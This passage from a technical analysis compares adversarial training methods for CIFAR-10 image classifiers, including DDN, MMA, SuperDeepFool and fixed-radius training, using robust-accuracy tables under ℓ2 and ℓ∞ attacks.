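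GAIRAT and MAIL do worse than the fixed-radius network on both measures and both datasets, so giving boundary samples more weight has worked no better here than giving them smaller perturbations. ReBAT with RAAT, which reduces perturbations only for the images very closest to the boundary, has the highest robust accuracy in the table. It also beats ReBAT alone by 0.5 to 0.9 points on every measure, although the second loss may account for part of the gain.

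### DDN and MMA training under an ℓ2 attack

The differences are much smaller under ℓ2 attacks. The next table shows CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5. Logan Engstrom and colleagues trained the first, a fixed-radius network on RobustBench, and Gowal and colleagues list its results. The ResNet-18 comes from Wang, Ye and colleagues.

| Training | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
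| Fixed radius | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| Fixed radius | ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 66.4% |
| DDN, cap 1 | WRN-28-10 | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| MMA, d_max 1 | WRN-28-4 | 88.0% | at most 66.2% |
| SuperDeepFool, cap 2.6 | WRN-28-10 | 90.8% | 68.1% |

Two of these figures need explanation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report AutoAttack results for several RobustBench models. The one with 89.05% clean and 66.4% robust accuracy is the DDN-trained network, judging by its clean accuracy, although the row cites a different paper. They list the MMA network's robust accuracy as 67.6%, the same as that of the model two rows above. This is probably a copying error, because Ding and colleagues' own attacks had already lowered it to 66.2%. The table uses 66.2% as an upper limit, since those attacks remain successful even if a later test misses them.

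The DDN-trained network has 1.8 points lower clean accuracy and 2.8 points lower robust accuracy than the fixed-radius ResNet-50. Compared with the fixed-radius ResNet-18, it has 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. But it is a WRN-28-10 with about 36 million parameters, more than either ResNet, and larger networks usually do better on both measures, so these comparisons do not show an advantage for DDN training.

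The MMA network is almost level with the fixed-radius ResNet-18 despite having about half as many parameters. Ding and colleagues also trained the same WRN-28-4 at fixed ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1.0, which allows a closer comparison. These networks had 89.1% and 83.3% clean accuracy, with 65.6% and 66.7% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Linear interpolation between them gives about 86% clean accuracy at 66.2% robust accuracy, 2 points below the MMA network.

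MMA training therefore does better than randomly mixing the two fixed-radius networks. It may not do better than a single network trained at, for example, a radius of 0.6, because the true curve probably lies above the straight line. The robust accuracies are also so close together that a half-point change, about the sampling error with 10,000 test images, would move the comparison point by more than 2 points of clean accuracy.

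The SuperDeepFool-trained network matches the ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 90.8%, and its robust accuracy is 1.1 points lower. However, that robust accuracy was measured on only 1,000 images. The DDN-trained network scored 67.5% on a test of that size and 66.4% in the other table, so the SuperDeepFool figure may also be about a point too high. The best minimum-norm network is therefore roughly equal to a good fixed-radius network, or slightly worse.

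Improvements unrelated to per-sample perturbation sizes have had a larger effect. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with weight averaging, a different activation function and a much larger network, and reached 90.9% clean accuracy and 74.5% robust accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack. Their robust accuracy is 5 points higher than the ResNet-50's at the same clean accuracy.

### Why the two norms may differ

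In the ℓ∞ comparison, MMA training has higher clean accuracy than fixed-radius training. In Ding and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison, its clean accuracy is only about a point lower, at nearly equal robustness. These results suggest that training at the boundary does not inherently reduce clean accuracy, since the reduction should then appear in both norms. The ℓ2 result also suggests that smaller perturbations near the boundary do not inherently destroy robustness, since the networks should then have lost several points of it.

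The large loss under ℓ∞ attacks probably has a more specific cause, such as the weak attack used in MMA's ℓ∞ training. Leaving misclassified images unperturbed is less likely to be the cause on its own, because MMA also does this in ℓ2 training.

The usual test radii may also matter. On 33.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, the fixed-radius PreActResNet-18 is correct without an attack but wrong under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255. For the fixed-radius ResNet-18 under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the share is 21.4%. These images have margins smaller than the test radius, so per-sample sizes would change the training of more images in the ℓ∞ case. Clean accuracy also has less room to recover in ℓ2, where Bunzel's average gap between defended and standard networks was less than half as large as in ℓ∞.

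MMA is the only one of these methods with results for training in both norms, so the contrast may reflect MMA's ℓ∞ version more than minimum-norm training in general. Training networks with a stronger ℓ∞ minimum-norm attack, such as FMN, and comparing them with fixed-radius networks at several radii would separate these explanations, provided all the networks were trained with the same treatment of misclassified images.
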